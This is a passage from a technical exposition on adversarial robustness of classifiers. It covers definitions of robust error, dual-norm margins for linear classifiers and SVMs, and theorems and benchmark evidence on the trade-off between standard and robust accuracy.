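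In some data, such as ambiguous handwriting, the same x can occur with different labels, so there is no true labelling function and the error-region figure is undefined. Delta-robust error is still defined, because it uses the label y that came with the particular x.

### Realizability

Awasthi and colleagues use two of these conditions in the same paper. They define an adversarial example by prediction change, sgn(g(x + z)) ≠ sgn(g(x)), but define delta-robust error by comparison with y. They warn that this could confuse readers because the two requirements may be incompatible, and because if the classifier mislabels x, a perturbation that corrects the label still counts as an adversarial example. For instance, the classifier sgn(x - 0.3) wrongly outputs -1 at 0.25. Moving the point to 0.32 corrects the output, so 0.32 is an adversarial example for 0.25 under the prediction-change definition.

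They address the incompatibility by assuming realizability, meaning that some classifier in the class has zero delta-robust error. They suppose that a true function exists whose label does not change within distance delta of any x that D can produce. This assumption, called truth proximity, guarantees that at least one classifier meets both requirements.

Even under realizability, a learned classifier can be wrong at x, and a perturbation can then correct the mistake. Awasthi and colleagues rule this out at the training points, because their learning algorithm requires the classifier to label all of them correctly. Any change of label that the algorithm finds near a training point is therefore a real mistake. They add that one could instead define an adversarial example by sgn(g(x + z)) ≠ y, and that their guarantees for finding such examples would still hold.

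The realizable assumption is strong because it requires points with different labels to be more than 2·delta apart. If a point labelled +1 and a point labelled -1 are at most 2·delta apart, their midpoint is in both balls, and whichever label a classifier gives it, one of the two points fails. The uniform distribution in the table violates this requirement at every positive delta. Gourdeau uses "realizable" for a weaker property, that the true labelling function belongs to the class of classifiers under study, and the same distribution is realizable for halfspaces in that sense. A theorem for "the realizable case" can therefore depend on quite different assumptions in different papers.

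Awasthi and colleagues say that in the non-realizable case, the choice of definition has different computational and statistical consequences. They leave open the question of when efficient robust learning is possible in that case.

### Is a ball the right neighbourhood?

Suggala and colleagues' objection that the true label may change within the ball leads to a fourth definition. They count x' as a failure only if f gets it wrong and a reference classifier, such as a human looking at the picture, gives x' the same label as x. Any such x' meets both the corrupted-instance and the error-region conditions. For the classifiers in the table, the error under this definition is 0 for the truth, 0.50 for the constant and 0.20 for sgn(x - 0.3). *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) lists a loss of this kind, along with two others, and notes that all three are equivalent when no allowed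 perturbation changes a true label. It also mentions that the allowed changes can depend on the label. For example, someone whose loan application will succeed has no reason to alter it.

Another response is to change the neighbourhood. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a perturbation safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it changes it. Their example is a photograph of a rose hip with four perturbations of the same l-infinity size. After noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, the picture still shows a rose hip, but the fourth perturbation turns it into a picture of something else. A ball large enough to contain the safe perturbations also contains the unsafe one, so a classifier that labels everything in that ball a rose hip is wrong about the changed picture. A smaller ball excludes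 the safe perturbations, which a good classifier ought to withstand.

The perturbations in this example have size 240/255, which is nearly the whole brightness range and 30 times the radius of 8/255 common in experiments on CIFAR-10. The example is therefore good evidence that any ball that covers both blur and noise of this strength also includes changes of class, but it is not evidence that balls of radius 8/255 do.

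Muthukumar and colleagues replace the norm with a measure they call projected displacement. A direction from x is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, they divide the length of the perturbation's component in that direction (or 0 if it points the other way) by the distance at which the true label first changes. The perturbation's threat is the largest of these ratios. If x + z has a different true label from x, then the direction of z is unsafe and the label first changes at or before distance ‖z‖, so the threat is at least 1. A perturbation with a threat below 1 therefore leaves the true label unchanged.

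To see how this differs from a norm, let the true label in the plane be sgn(x₁) and consider steps of length 1 from the point (1, 0). A step straight towards the boundary has threat 1, a step directly away from it has threat 0, and a step parallel to it has threat 1/2. The parallel step has a positive threat because it has a component along the diagonal direction that leads to (0, 1). The measure separates three steps that the l2 norm treats as equal, but it still overstates the threat of some safe perturbations, since no parallel step changes the label.

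Like the error-region definition, this exact version requires the true labels around x. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training data, using the directions from x to examples of other classes. With this estimate, a threat below 1 is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) keeps the ball but lets its size vary. The size is set by a Bayes predictor, a classifier that outputs the more likely label at each point. A labelled point (x, y) fails if f mislabels x, or if f is not constant on the largest ball around x on which the Bayes predictor is constant. Taken literally, this definition makes sgn(x - 0.001) fail at nearly every positive point, even though its standard error is only 0.0005 for the distribution in the table. At x = 0.5, the true label is constant out to a distance of 0.5, but the classifier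 is constant only out to 0.499. The paper acknowledges that estimating this loss from a sample is not straightforward, because the loss depends on the unknown Bayes predictor, and proposes an empirical substitute.

The argument for a fixed ball is that it is easy to use. Muthukumar and colleagues, who propose a different measure, call it a natural starting point because it applies to any task and is quick to compute with. Many attacks repeatedly take a step and then project the result back to the nearest allowed perturbation. For an l-infinity ball, this only requires clipping each coordinate's change to between -delta and delta. Their measure also allows efficient projection, which let them adapt AutoAttack to it. Measures of visual similarity based on neural networks match human perception better than norms do, but adversaries can fool those networks too.

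A fixed ball also makes a certificate easier to interpret. The claim that f outputs y everywhere within 8/255 of x involves only f, x, y and the radius, so someone who distrusts the training data can still check it. If the neighbourhood is estimated from data, the same proof covers only the perturbations that the estimate includes. A certificate for f does not show that y is the correct label throughout the ball, which depends on the task.

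## Linear threshold functions, where robust error has an exact formula

A Lipschitz constant usually gives only a lower bound on the margin. For a linear threshold function (halfspace), the bound is exact, so the score at a point and a norm of the weights are enough to determine whether the point is robust at any given radius.

### Deriving the formula

Take the halfspace sgn(w·x + b), with w not zero, and a labelled point (x, y). After a perturbation z, the score margin is

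y(w·(x + z) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·z).

The first term doesn't involve z, so the adversary only has to make y(w·z) as negative as possible. Write z = r·u, where u has norm 1 and r is between 0 and delta. The largest possible value of w·u is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. Since -u has the same norm as u, the smallest possible value is -‖w‖\*. The adversary can therefore bring y(w·u) down to -‖w‖\* whichever label y is, and does the most damage with r = delta:

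lowest score margin in the ball = y(w·x + b) - delta·‖w‖\*.

The point passes if this number is positive and fails if it is negative. If it is exactly zero, a point with label +1 passes and a point with label -1 fails, as before. A correctly labelled point therefore has margin

rho = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖\*,

and a mislabelled point has margin 0 as before. Averaging over D gives

delta-robust error = Pr[y(w·x + b) < delta·‖w‖\*] + Pr[y(w·x + b) = delta·‖w‖\* and y = -1].

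In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) prove the same identity with w rescaled to have dual norm 1, but they count every tie as an error. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) state it with the tie rule used here. Both papers use it to turn robust learning from noisy data into the older problem of learning a halfspace with a margin.

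### The worst perturbation in each norm

Under the l-infinity norm, no coordinate of z exceeds delta in size, so

w·z ≤ |w₁||z₁| + … + |wₙ||zₙ| ≤ delta·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Both inequalities become equalities when each zᵢ is delta times the sign of wᵢ, so the dual norm is the l1 norm of w. To attack a point with label +1, the adversary sets zᵢ = -delta where wᵢ is positive and zᵢ = +delta where wᵢ is negative. For label -1, it uses the opposite signs. Where wᵢ is zero, the choice of zᵢ has no effect on the attack.

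Awasthi and colleagues state this as Claim 4.2. Their algorithm finds an adversarial example for a halfspace whenever one exists. It runs in linear time because it checks the sign of each weight once, which takes 784 checks for a 784-pixel image. Since such an attack succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists, the 99% error that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on their halfspace for 3s and 7s is the robust error on those images, not just a lower bound.

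Under the l2 norm, w·z is at most the product of the l2 norms of w and z, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when z points along w. The l2 norm is thus its own dual, and the worst perturbation moves the point straight towards the hyperplane. Under the l1 norm, the adversary does best by putting the whole perturbation on the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the dual norm is the l-infinity norm.

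For example, let w = (3, 4), b = -5, x = (3, 1) and y = +1. The score is 9 + 4 - 5 = 8.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Margin | Shortest move to the boundary | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (-8/7, -8/7) | (13/7, -1/7) |
| l2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (-0.96, -1.28) | (2.04, -0.28) |
| l1 | 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (0, -2) | (3, -1) |

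All three boundary points satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At delta = 1.5, the lowest score is 8 - 10.5 = -2.5 in the l-infinity ball, 8 - 7.5 = 0.5 in the l2 ball and 8 - 6 = 2 in the l1 ball, so the point fails under l-infinity and passes under the other two norms.

The worst perturbation against a halfspace depends on the label but not on x, so an adversary needs only two, one for each label.

### Robust error for two Gaussian classes

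Suppose the labels +1 and -1 are equally common and x has 100 coordinates. Given the label y, the coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0.3·y and variance 1. The classifier outputs the sign of their sum, so w is the all-ones vector and b = 0.

The score margin y(w·x) is a sum of 100 independent Gaussians, each with mean 0.3 and variance 1. It is therefore Gaussian with mean 30, variance 100 and standard deviation 10. The l1 norm of w is 100, so under l-infinity perturbations a point fails when its score margin is below 100·delta. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t,

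delta-robust error = Φ((100·delta - 30)/10) = Φ(10·delta - 3).

The l2 norm of w is only 10, so the robust error for l2 perturbations is Φ(delta - 3). For l1 perturbations, the dual norm is 1 and the robust error is Φ(delta/10 - 3).

| delta | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.26% | 0.14% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.47% | 0.15% |

Changing each of the 100 coordinates by 0.2 is a perturbation of l2 size 2, and the l2 formula at delta = 2 gives the same 15.9% as the l-infinity formula at delta = 0.2.

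Every point with label +1 has the same worst perturbation, so the l-infinity adversary shifts the whole class towards the other one, changing its mean from 0.3 to 0.3 - delta in each coordinate. At delta = 0.3, both means reach zero and half of all points are misclassified. No other classifier can do better at this radius, because the adversary can make the two classes identically distributed. At delta = 0.4, the means have crossed, and the halfspace does worse than a classifier that always outputs +1, whose robust error is 50% at every radius.

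### Perturbation sets other than balls

The derivation still works if the adversary picks z from any bounded set that contains -z whenever it contains z. The largest value of w·z over the set replaces delta·‖w‖\*. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) gives the example of photographs taken under very different background light, where each pixel can change a lot but all pixels change by nearly the same amount. In the extreme case where every pixel changes by the same t, with |t| at most t₀, the score can fall by up to t₀·|w₁ + … + wₙ|. A halfspace whose weights sum to zero is therefore completely robust to these lighting changes, however large ‖w‖\* is.

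Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 makes the set of allowed changes depend on x. A black pixel cannot get darker, so an adversary trying to lower the score gains nothing from a positive weight there. The worst change is still easy to find one pixel at a time, by moving each pixel in the harmful direction until it has changed by delta or reached the end of its range.

For more complicated sets, even a linear score can be hard to certify. Montasser and colleagues show that, for convex sets of allowed inputs, an efficient way to decide whether any given halfspace fails at x would also give an efficient approximate test of whether a point belongs to the set. If that test is intractable, so is computing the robust error. They also note that a halfspace is correct on a set exactly when it is correct on the set's convex hull, so an adversary limited to the corners of the l-infinity ball is essentially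 as strong as one with access to all of it.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a learning method that, when some hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, picks the hyperplane with the largest minimum margin. By the formula, it maximises the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖\* over the training points (xᵢ, yᵢ). Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes nothing, so one can fix the smallest score margin at 1. The smallest margin is then 1/‖w‖\*, and the problem becomes

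minimise ‖w‖\* subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The standard SVM minimises the l2 norm of w, whereas for l-infinity perturbations one would minimise the l1 norm. Either resulting halfspace has zero empirical robust error at every radius below its smallest margin, and no halfspace has zero empirical robust error at a radius above that margin.

At larger radii the SVM may be a poor choice. Suppose the training set on the number line has five points at 0 with label -1, four at 10 with label +1, and one at 1 with label +1. The SVM puts its boundary at 0.5. At delta = 2, all six points at 0 and 1 are within delta of the boundary, so its empirical robust error is 6/10. A boundary at 5 mislabels the point at 1 but gives every other point a margin of 5, so its robust error is 1/10.

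When no hyperplane separates the data, SVMs use the hinge loss, max(1 - y(w·x + b), 0), which is at least 1 at every mislabelled point and falls to zero once the score margin reaches 1. The regularised SVM minimises

c·‖w‖\* + the sum of the hinge losses on the training points,

where the constant c sets the weight of the penalty on w. (The usual version squares the norm, which gives the same classifiers with a different value of c.) Xu and colleagues prove that, for non-separable data, this is the same as minimising the worst total hinge loss when an adversary may perturb the training points by amounts z₁, …, zₘ whose norms add up to at most c. The penalty, which many people had seen as a way to limit the complexity of the classifier, is thus exactly the damage that the adversary can do.

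The proof uses the dual norm to bound how much loss the adversary can add and to show that the bound is attained. A perturbation of size r lowers a score margin by at most r·‖w‖\*, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score margin falls, so the adversary can add at most c·‖w‖\* in total. It adds exactly that much by using its whole budget on one mislabelled point, where the hinge loss rises as fast as the score margin falls. Non-separable data always contain such a point.

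This adversary has a single budget for the whole training set, whereas the adversary in delta-robust error can move every point by delta. In the earlier five-point sample, with w = 1 and b = 0, the hinge losses are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.7, which add up to 3.2. A shared budget of 0.5 raises the total to 3.7, while a separate budget of 0.5 for each point raises it to 5.1. The losses at 2.0 and -1.1 rise by less than 0.5 because those points start with score margins above 1. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too conservative for noise, which is unlikely to hit every point in the worst way at once. That argument does not apply to an adversary who attacks each input after training.

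Regularisation still limits delta-robust error. If a training point fails at radius delta, its hinge loss after the worst perturbation is at least 1, and the perturbation added at most delta·‖w‖\* to it. Averaging over the training points gives

empirical delta-robust error ≤ average hinge loss + delta·‖w‖\*.

A small penalty term and a small average loss therefore guarantee robustness, but the bound can be loose. On the five-point sample at delta = 0.5, the bound is 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14, while the true value is 0.6.

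Xu and colleagues also use robustness to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. They treat new points as perturbed copies of training points and show that, as the sample grows, almost every new point can be paired with a training point of the same label within any fixed distance. Their proof divides the input space into small cells and needs more samples than there are cells. For 784-pixel images and a pairing distance of 1, the cells have side 1/28, and there are at least 10^1100 of them. The theorem holds in the limit of infinite data, but it can't explain why SVMs do well on samples of realistic size.

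### The step that requires a linear score

The derivation relies on the perturbed score being the original score plus w·z. With a nonlinear score, the effect of z depends on x and is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the coordinates.

SVMs often use nonlinear scores. A kernel SVM maps x to a point in a higher-dimensional feature space and applies a halfspace there, so the formula gives the exact margin in the feature space. For the Gaussian kernel exp(-‖x - x'‖²/2), with l2 distances, a perturbation z moves the mapped point by √(2 - 2·exp(-‖z‖²/2)), which is at most ‖z‖. The margin in the input space is therefore at least the margin in the feature space. It can be much larger, since the nearest point on the feature-space hyperplane may not correspond to any input. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, report a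 counterexample to a theorem of Xu and colleagues that links robustness in the two spaces. The lower bound for the Gaussian kernel does not rely on that theorem.

With a quadratic score, the change from x to x + z includes products such as z₁z₂, so the best sign for one coordinate depends on the signs of others. Let

g(x) = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃,

and take the origin with label +1 under l-infinity perturbations. The gradient there is zero, so a linear approximation predicts that no perturbation changes the label. Each product can fall to -delta² if its two coordinates have opposite signs, which would suggest a lowest score of 1 - 3·delta². But three coordinates can't all have opposite signs from one another. The best the adversary can do is to make two products negative and leave the third positive, for a lowest score of 1 - delta² and a margin of 1. With three coordinates one can check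 all eight sign patterns by hand, but each further coordinate doubles their number.

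## How robust error differs from standard error

A classifier's robust error can be anywhere from its standard error to 100%. The difference depends on how much of the data lies near the decision boundary. Researchers disagree about whether lowering one error must raise the other.

### An exact decomposition

A labelled point (x, y) fails the robustness test if the classifier f mislabels x itself, or if f labels x correctly but gives a different label to some other point in the ball. No point does both, and every failing point does one or the other, so

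delta-robust error = standard error + Pr[f(x) = y, but f(x') ≠ y for some x' within delta of x].

The last term is the gap between the two errors. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, credits a decomposition along these lines to Zhang and colleagues.

As shown earlier, delta-robust error is at least the boundary volume and at most the standard error plus the boundary volume. Subtracting the standard error gives

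boundary volume - standard error ≤ gap ≤ boundary volume.

If a classifier has a standard error of 1%, its boundary volume therefore determines the gap to within one percentage point.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) describes robust error geometrically. For each label, it enlarges the region where the classifier is wrong by a ball of radius delta. The robust error is the probability that a point with that label lands in the enlarged region, averaged over the labels. It exceeds standard error by the probability of landing in the added shell. For small l2 perturbations, the shell is about delta thick, so this probability is roughly delta times the area of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. Standard error doesn't depend on this area.

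### Zero standard error with almost no robustness

The gap between robust and standard error can be very large, as the product classifier sgn(x₁x₂…x₁₀₀) shows. Lange and Vasilyan used this classifier to illustrate boundary volume. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correct label is the classifier's own output, its standard error is 0.

To change the sign of the product, an adversary must move at least one coordinate to zero or across it. The cheapest way is to move only the coordinate closest to zero, so the margin is the smallest of the 100 absolute values, in any of the three norms. A point survives only if all 100 coordinates are further than delta from zero:

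delta-robust error = 1 - Pr[|x₁| > delta]¹⁰⁰.

A single coordinate lies within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.8% and within 0.05 with probability 4%. The table compares the product with the halfspace sgn(x₁), again using each classifier's own output as the correct label.

| delta | Robust error of sgn(x₁) | Robust error of sgn(x₁x₂…x₁₀₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 98% |

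A typical point is at an l2 distance of about 10 from the origin, so a move of 0.05 is 0.5% of that distance. The median margin is 0.009 for the product classifier and 0.67 for the halfspace. Testing on unperturbed points would not reveal this difference, because both classifiers label all of them correctly.

As in the earlier parity example, a constant classifier has a lower robust error here than the true labeling function (50% against 98% at delta = 0.05). This is arguably a problem with the labels, since the correct label changes inside nearly every ball. But the two errors can also favor different classifiers on more ordinary data.

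### Two classifiers for the same data

Suppose that two equally common classes each have 101 Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 0.5. For label +1, the mean is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of the other 100. For label -1, all the means have the opposite sign. The adversary makes l-infinity perturbations.

The classifier with the lowest standard error is the halfspace whose weights w equal the class means (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). Its score margin has mean 1 + 100·0.01 = 2 and standard deviation 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71. By the dual-norm formula, a perturbation of size delta can lower the score margin by delta times the l1 norm of w, which is 1 + 100·0.1 = 11. An alternative is to ignore the 100 weak coordinates and output sgn(x₁). The score margin then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the adversary can lower it by only delta. The errors are therefore

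Φ((11·delta - 2)/0.71) for all coordinates, and Φ((delta - 1)/0.5) for the first alone.

| delta | All coordinates | First coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 5.5% |

The 100 weak coordinates reduce the standard error tenfold because their noise mostly averages out. But at delta = 0.2 the adversary can shift each of their means from 0.1 to -0.1, which makes them indicate the wrong class as reliably as they had indicated the right one.

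A coordinate with mean μᵢ and a positive weight wᵢ adds wᵢ·μᵢ to the average score margin and lets the adversary subtract wᵢ·delta, so it helps only if μᵢ exceeds delta. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best halfspace against l-infinity perturbations uses soft-thresholded means as weights. Soft-thresholding moves each mean towards zero by delta, stopping at zero. At delta = 0.2 the weights become (0.8, 0, …, 0), which is the first-coordinate rule.

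No other kind of classifier can do better at this radius. Suppose the adversary always moves the first coordinate by 0.2 and the others by 0.1, all towards the opposite class. The class means become (0.8, 0, …, 0) and (-0.8, 0, …, 0), and no classifier can separate these two distributions with an error below Φ(-0.8/0.5) = 5.5%. Only a classifier that agrees with the all-coordinates halfspace almost everywhere achieves the lowest possible standard error, 0.23%, so no single classifier minimises both errors.

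### The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved a stronger result about similar data. The labels are again equally common. A strong coordinate x₁ equals the label y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and -y otherwise. Each of d weak coordinates is Gaussian with mean η·y and variance 1. If η is at least 3/√d, the average of the weak coordinates has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time.

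The theorem states that if the l-infinity radius is at least 2η, every classifier with standard error s satisfies

1 - robust error ≤ s·p/(1 - p).

The proof uses an adversary that leaves x₁ alone and shifts every weak coordinate by 2η towards the wrong class. The weak coordinates of a point with label y then have exactly the distribution that they normally have for label -y. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unperturbed points where x₁ is right, and c its error rate where x₁ is wrong, so that

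s = p·a + (1 - p)·c.

Now take a point with label y and x₁ = y. After the shift, it looks exactly like an unperturbed point with label -y whose strong coordinate is wrong. On such points the classifier outputs y with probability c. That would be a mistake on the unperturbed point, but it is the right answer for the perturbed one. In the same way, a point where x₁ was wrong gets the right label with probability a after the shift. The accuracy against this adversary is therefore

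p·c + (1 - p)·a,

which is at most p/(1 - p) times s. An adversary that chose its perturbations better could only lower it further.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 - p) is 19. A classifier with a standard error of 1% has a robust error of at least 81%, and one with a standard error of 4% has a robust error of at least 24%. The rule sgn(x₁) has a standard error of 5%, and its robust error is also 5% for any radius below 1, so the bound is tight at that standard error. The required radius can be small compared with x₁, which is always 1 or -1. With 10,000 weak coordinates, η can be 0.03 and the radius 0.06.

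More training data would not help, since the theorem holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The theorem does require p to be less than 1, because if the strong coordinate were always right, sgn(x₁) would have no standard or robust errors. It also requires that the adversary can move every weak coordinate by the full distance between the class means.

Tsipras and colleagues also tested neural networks under adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for harmful perturbations of the training images and fits the network to them. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had 92.2% accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) and 0% under attack at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Adversarial training at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. Accuracy under attack at those radii was 69.9%, 57.8% and 41.9%.

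This pattern isn't universal. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, adversarial training at an l2 radius of 0.5 slightly raised clean accuracy, from 99.31% to 99.41%. It also helped when there were few training images. The CIFAR-10 results fit the theorem, but the drop in accuracy could also come from shortcomings of the training method.

### The effects of norm, class balance and a third class

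The norm alone can decide whether the best classifiers differ. Dobriban and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with means μ and -μ, variance 1 in every coordinate, and l2 perturbations with delta < ‖μ‖₂. If a fraction π of the points has label +1, the lowest possible robust error belongs to the halfspace

sgn((1 - delta/‖μ‖₂)·(μ·x) - ½·ln((1 - π)/π)).

Setting delta = 0 gives the halfspace with the lowest standard error. When the classes are balanced, the logarithm is zero and the positive factor in front of μ·x doesn't affect the sign, so the same halfspace minimises both standard and robust error. The trade-off in the 101-coordinate example therefore disappears under l2 perturbations. At an l2 radius of 0.2, the all-coordinates halfspace has a robust error of 0.76%, compared with 5.5% for the first-coordinate rule.

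The proof relies on Gaussian isoperimetry, the theorem that among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, halfspaces gain the least probability when enlarged by an l2 ball. Dobriban and colleagues used this to show that for every classifier of these two classes, some halfspace is at least as good on both errors. A deep network therefore could not improve on the best halfspaces here, however much data and computing power were used to train it.

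If the classes have different sizes, a trade-off returns. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate it with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and delta = 0.5. The best threshold for μ·x is 0.69 for the standard error and 1.39 for the robust error. Their formulas give these values:

| Threshold on μ·x | Standard error | Robust error | Unperturbed +1 points mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

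The adversary in effect moves the class means closer together, from 1 and -1 to 0.5 and -0.5. A point's position is then less informative about its label, so the best classifier relies more on which label is common. As a result, the more robust threshold mislabels nearly two thirds of the rare class even when nobody attacks.

With three classes, the most robust classifier may never output one of the labels. For example, suppose three Gaussian classes on the number line have means -2, 0 and 2 and variance 1, and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The classifier with the lowest standard error gives the middle label to points between about -0.92 and 0.92. Its standard error is 20.5%, and its robust error at delta = 0.5 is 39.9%. A classifier that splits the line at 0 and never outputs the middle label misclassifies every point from the middle class, which raises the standard error to 31.6%.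 But its robust error is only 34.7%, because the outer classes are much further from any boundary.

Dobriban and colleagues derived the best thresholds for classifiers that divide the line into at most three intervals, as these two do. They found that the best middle interval is either empty or more than 2·delta wide. An adversary could push every middle-class point out of a narrower interval, so the interval would only cause errors on points from the outer classes. The best classifier can therefore change abruptly as delta changes. In this example, the best middle interval is about 1.76 wide when delta is just below 0.35 and empty when delta is just above it.

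### Concentration in high dimension

Trade-off theorems compare classifiers on particular data, while concentration results limit every classifier for a given distribution of inputs, whatever the correct labels are. The concentration results use the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any region that isn't extremely small.

Diochnos and colleagues proved such a result for strings of n random bits, some of which the adversary may flip. If a classifier's standard error is 1%, then for at least half of all strings, flipping at most 1.52·√n bits produces a string that the classifier mislabels. With 10,000 bits, that is 152 flips, or about 1.5% of the string. For large n, about 1.17·√n flips are enough. Doubling the number of flips raises the share of such strings from half to 99%.

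The reason is again isoperimetric. Among all sets of strings with a given probability, the ones that grow most slowly under bit flips are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within some number of flips of a center. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so the ball with probability 1% centered at the all-zeros string contains the strings with fewer than about n/2 - 1.16·√n ones. An adversary that can flip 1.16·√n bits can reach this ball from any string with up to n/2 ones, which is half of all strings. Any other error region with probability 1% is at least as easy to reach.

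Reducing the standard error helps only a little. For any standard error s other than exactly zero, the guaranteed number of flips is √(n·ln(1/s)/2). Lowering s from 1% to one in a million raises this number from 1.52·√n to 2.63·√n.

Diochnos and colleagues proved this for the error-region definition, in which the perturbed string must itself be misclassified. Delta-robust error has a related limit that applies even to a classifier that labels every unperturbed string correctly. Suppose a classifier outputs each label on at least 1% of strings. By the same isoperimetric bound, 3.04·√n flips are enough to reach a +1 output from 99% of strings and a -1 output from 99%. At least 98% of strings can reach both outputs, so they count as errors whatever their correct labels are. The delta-robust error at that radius is therefore at least 98%.

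Uniformly random bits are a poor model of photographs, because natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and there can be wide gaps between the classes. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

### When classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that such gaps exist, and that the trade-off is therefore not inherent in image classification. The earlier argument about midpoints showed that zero robust error requires points with different labels to be more than 2·delta apart. They prove the converse, that if classes are this far apart, some classifier has zero standard error and zero robust error.

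Let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all points that can occur with label +1 and label -1, and suppose that the distance between the two sets is greater than 2·delta. Define the score

g(x) = (distance from x to X₋) - (distance from x to X₊).

For a point x with label +1, the distance to X₊ is 0 and the distance to X₋ is more than 2·delta. Moving x by at most delta changes each distance by at most delta. The distance to X₊ is then at most delta and the distance to X₋ is still more than delta, so the score stays positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers label -1. The classifier sgn(g(x)) therefore has standard error 0 and delta-robust error 0 in any norm.

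Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest l-infinity distances between differently labelled images in four datasets. These included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of the large ImageNet photograph collection into a few broad classes.

| Dataset | Typical delta | Needed gap (2·delta) | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap from test to training set |
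|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The gap within the SVHN training set excludes three of its 73,257 images, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images that do not fit the pattern.

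The theorems on the two sides are compatible because they assume different things about the data, and the disagreement is about which assumption fits real images. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires classes that an adversary can make hard to tell apart. Their classes overlap even before any perturbation, since Gaussians extend over the whole space and the strong coordinate is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues assume classes that never come within 2·delta of each other. Dobriban and colleagues note that their own Gaussian classes are not separated either, and that cutting off enough of the tails to separate them would lead to a large test error.

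The measured gaps are weaker evidence on this point than they appear, because they cover only the images in the datasets, while the theorem is about all the images that can occur. In high dimensions, a finite sample can look well separated even when the distribution isn't. For example, if 60,000 points are drawn from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak coordinates and p = 0.95, two points with opposite labels will almost always differ greatly in at least one coordinate. Even the closest such pair would be about 4.4 apart in l-infinity distance, around 36 times the gap of 0.12 required for a radius of 0.06. Yet at that radius every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%, and any classifier with a standard error of 1% has a robust error of at least 81%.

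Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. The measurements suggest that close pairs of differently labelled images are at least too rare to show up in the test sets. Such pairs are also rare in the Gaussian example, so their rarity alone can't settle whether robust and accurate classifiers exist. The fact that people can recognise slightly altered photographs is probably better evidence that they do. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if such classifiers exist, the best current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose it when trained not to use them.

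Yang and colleagues attribute much of the observed trade-off to poor generalization, meaning that networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack, but only 43.5% of test images.

They then added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. On SVHN they combined it with TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the network's output within the ball. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both errors fell, so this network had not reached any unavoidable trade-off between them. The attack was fairly weak, at only ten steps, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower. Robust learning may also need more data than ordinary learning, which would cause the same generalization problem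 without any conflict between the two errors.

### Clean and attacked accuracy on image benchmarks

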